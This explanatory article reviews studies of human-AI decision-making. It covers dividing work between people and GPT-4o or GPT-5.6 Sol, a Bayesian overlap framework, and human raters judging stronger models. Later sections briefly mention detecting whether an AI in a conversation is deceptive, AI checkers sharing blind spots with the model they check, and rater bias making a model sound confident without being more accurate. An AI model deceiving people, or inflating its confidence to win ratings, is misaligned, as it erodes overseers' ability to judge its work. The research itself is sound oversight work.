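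The best arrangement also left little for training to add. A statistical rule that made the best use of both the AI's probabilities and people's own would have been right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than that arrangement. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements made no clear difference, since a probability near 50% provides little information.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky acknowledge that society may prefer people to make the final decisions. If so, their results suggest that a display with three levels would work as well as exact probabilities. Dividing the work also depends on the AI being well calibrated on the cases it decides, and developers would have to recheck this whenever the AI or the cases changed.

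### What a stronger AI changes

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was among the strongest in mid-2026. They collected its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to each probability as they had in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
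| People decide everything, seeing the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best division of work adds 2.3 points to what GPT-4o achieves alone, but only 0.4 points to what GPT-5.6 Sol achieves alone. With GPT-5.6 Sol, people would still decide roughly one in seven statements, but on most of these they do only slightly better than the AI.

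Even 0.4 points may be too high. The participants could search the web and GPT-4o couldn't, so they could often find evidence it lacked. If GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence is still low after it searches the web, a person using the same search engine will probably find less to add.

The model's real accuracy is also probably higher than 86.4%. The researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If that share held for all its apparent errors, its true error rate would be about 5%, although 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

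The value of human calibration therefore depends on who decides. If the AI can decide alone, better-calibrated people add very little. If people must decide everything, their mistakes do more harm as the AI improves. People working with GPT-4o do slightly better than the AI alone, but with GPT-5.6 Sol they do 3.4 points worse. Good calibration would prevent that loss, but people could also prevent it by copying the AI every time.

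Someone choosing between their own answer and an AI's can improve on the AI's accuracy by at most the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and they are right. If they are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, that share is 14 cases in 100 when the AI is right 80% of the time, 3.5 when it is right 95% of the time, and 0.7 when it is right 99% of the time.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

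The gain needn't shrink this way if people have information that the AI can't get. Suppose that in 4% of cases the answer depends on something only the doctor knows, such as what the patient said in the room, and the AI gets half of these wrong. Even if the AI's error rate on all other cases falls from 10% to 1%, the doctor can still raise overall accuracy by 2 percentage points.

To do so, the doctor has to recognise those cases. Suppose they also overrule the AI on 2% of cases in which they have no special information and the AI is right 99% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, that would cancel almost all of the gain. Good case-by-case judgment can therefore still be valuable with a very accurate AI, even though there are few cases in which to use it.

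*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* expresses the benefit of an AI's help as

$$\text{benefit} = \underbrace{v(A,H) - v(H)}_{\text{value of what the AI adds}} - \;\text{loss from using it badly}$$

where $v(H)$ is how much an ideal decision-maker could gain from the person's information alone, and $v(A,H)$ is the gain from the person's and the AI's information together. What an AI adds can be very different from what it is worth alone. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, doctors treat only if its probability exceeds 50%, and the doctor and the AI each have independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 20. Either piece of evidence alone raises the probability to about 17%, which changes nothing. Together they raise it to 80%, and the patient gets treatment.

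In the framework, if people keep treating an AI's evidence as independent of their own, the effect of improving the AI depends on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

- With low overlap, the AI's help improves people's decisions from the start, but eventually the AI does better alone.
- With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice. A stronger AI helps them, and a stronger one still does better alone.
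- With high overlap, the best choice goes straight from the person alone to the AI alone.

In this model, automation eventually becomes the better choice in every case, but only because people never improve at using the AI's information. An ideal decision-maker who saw both sources could never do worse than the AI, since they could always copy it. Teaching people about overlap would therefore delay the point at which automation becomes better.

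The model also holds overlap roughly constant as an AI improves, which is reasonable if the AI keeps using the same sources. Giving it web search or access to patient records would change the overlap and could remove people's advantage.

### Helping people where the AI is unsure

Xu and colleagues tested what people could add to GPT-5-mini on the questions where it was least confident. The AI alone got 37.7% of these right, and unaided people got 28.4%. When people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each, they got 38.3% right, which beats the AI by less than one question in a test set of 122. People improved by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, they improved by only 5.3 points, a gain that wasn't statistically significant. They mostly got better at accepting the AI's correct answers, and did not clearly get better at catching its mistakes.

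Xu and colleagues also had the AI split each question into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual questions that required a search. It made no difference on questions about detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

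### Rating the answers of stronger models

AI developers also ask people to rate answers from models that may know more than the raters do. Often nobody knows the correct answer. Most of the remedies above are then hard to apply, because they rely on known outcomes to recalibrate the AI, estimate a person's accuracy or decide which cases to automate.

Disagreements alone can't show whether a rater or a model is more accurate. If their errors are independent and they disagree on 38% of yes-or-no questions, the rater might be right 70% of the time and the model 80%, or the other way round.

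When developers test raters on questions with known answers, the results may not carry over to open questions. Questions with known answers are probably easier, and the hard-easy effect suggests that raters who seem well calibrated on them could be overconfident on the open ones.

Raters' mistakes can also spread to a model if developers train it on their ratings. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, readers judged longer and more confident-sounding answers more likely to be correct, whether or not they were. Training on such ratings could make a model's answers longer and sound more confident without making them more accurate.

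Leaving the rating to another AI is also risky because, as Xu and colleagues point out, it may share blind spots with the model it is checking. People's errors overlap less with an AI's than another AI's do, so a person can sometimes catch what a more accurate AI would miss. On Xu and colleagues' three sets of deception questions, the majority answer of several people was about as accurate as GPT-5-mini on one set (83% vs. 82%) but less accurate on the other two (73% vs. 82% and 42% vs. 58%).

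Some ratings concern what people want rather than what is true, and raters have information about their own preferences that a model may lack. A person can tell whether a summary covers what they hoped to learn, but may have no way of knowing whether it is accurate.
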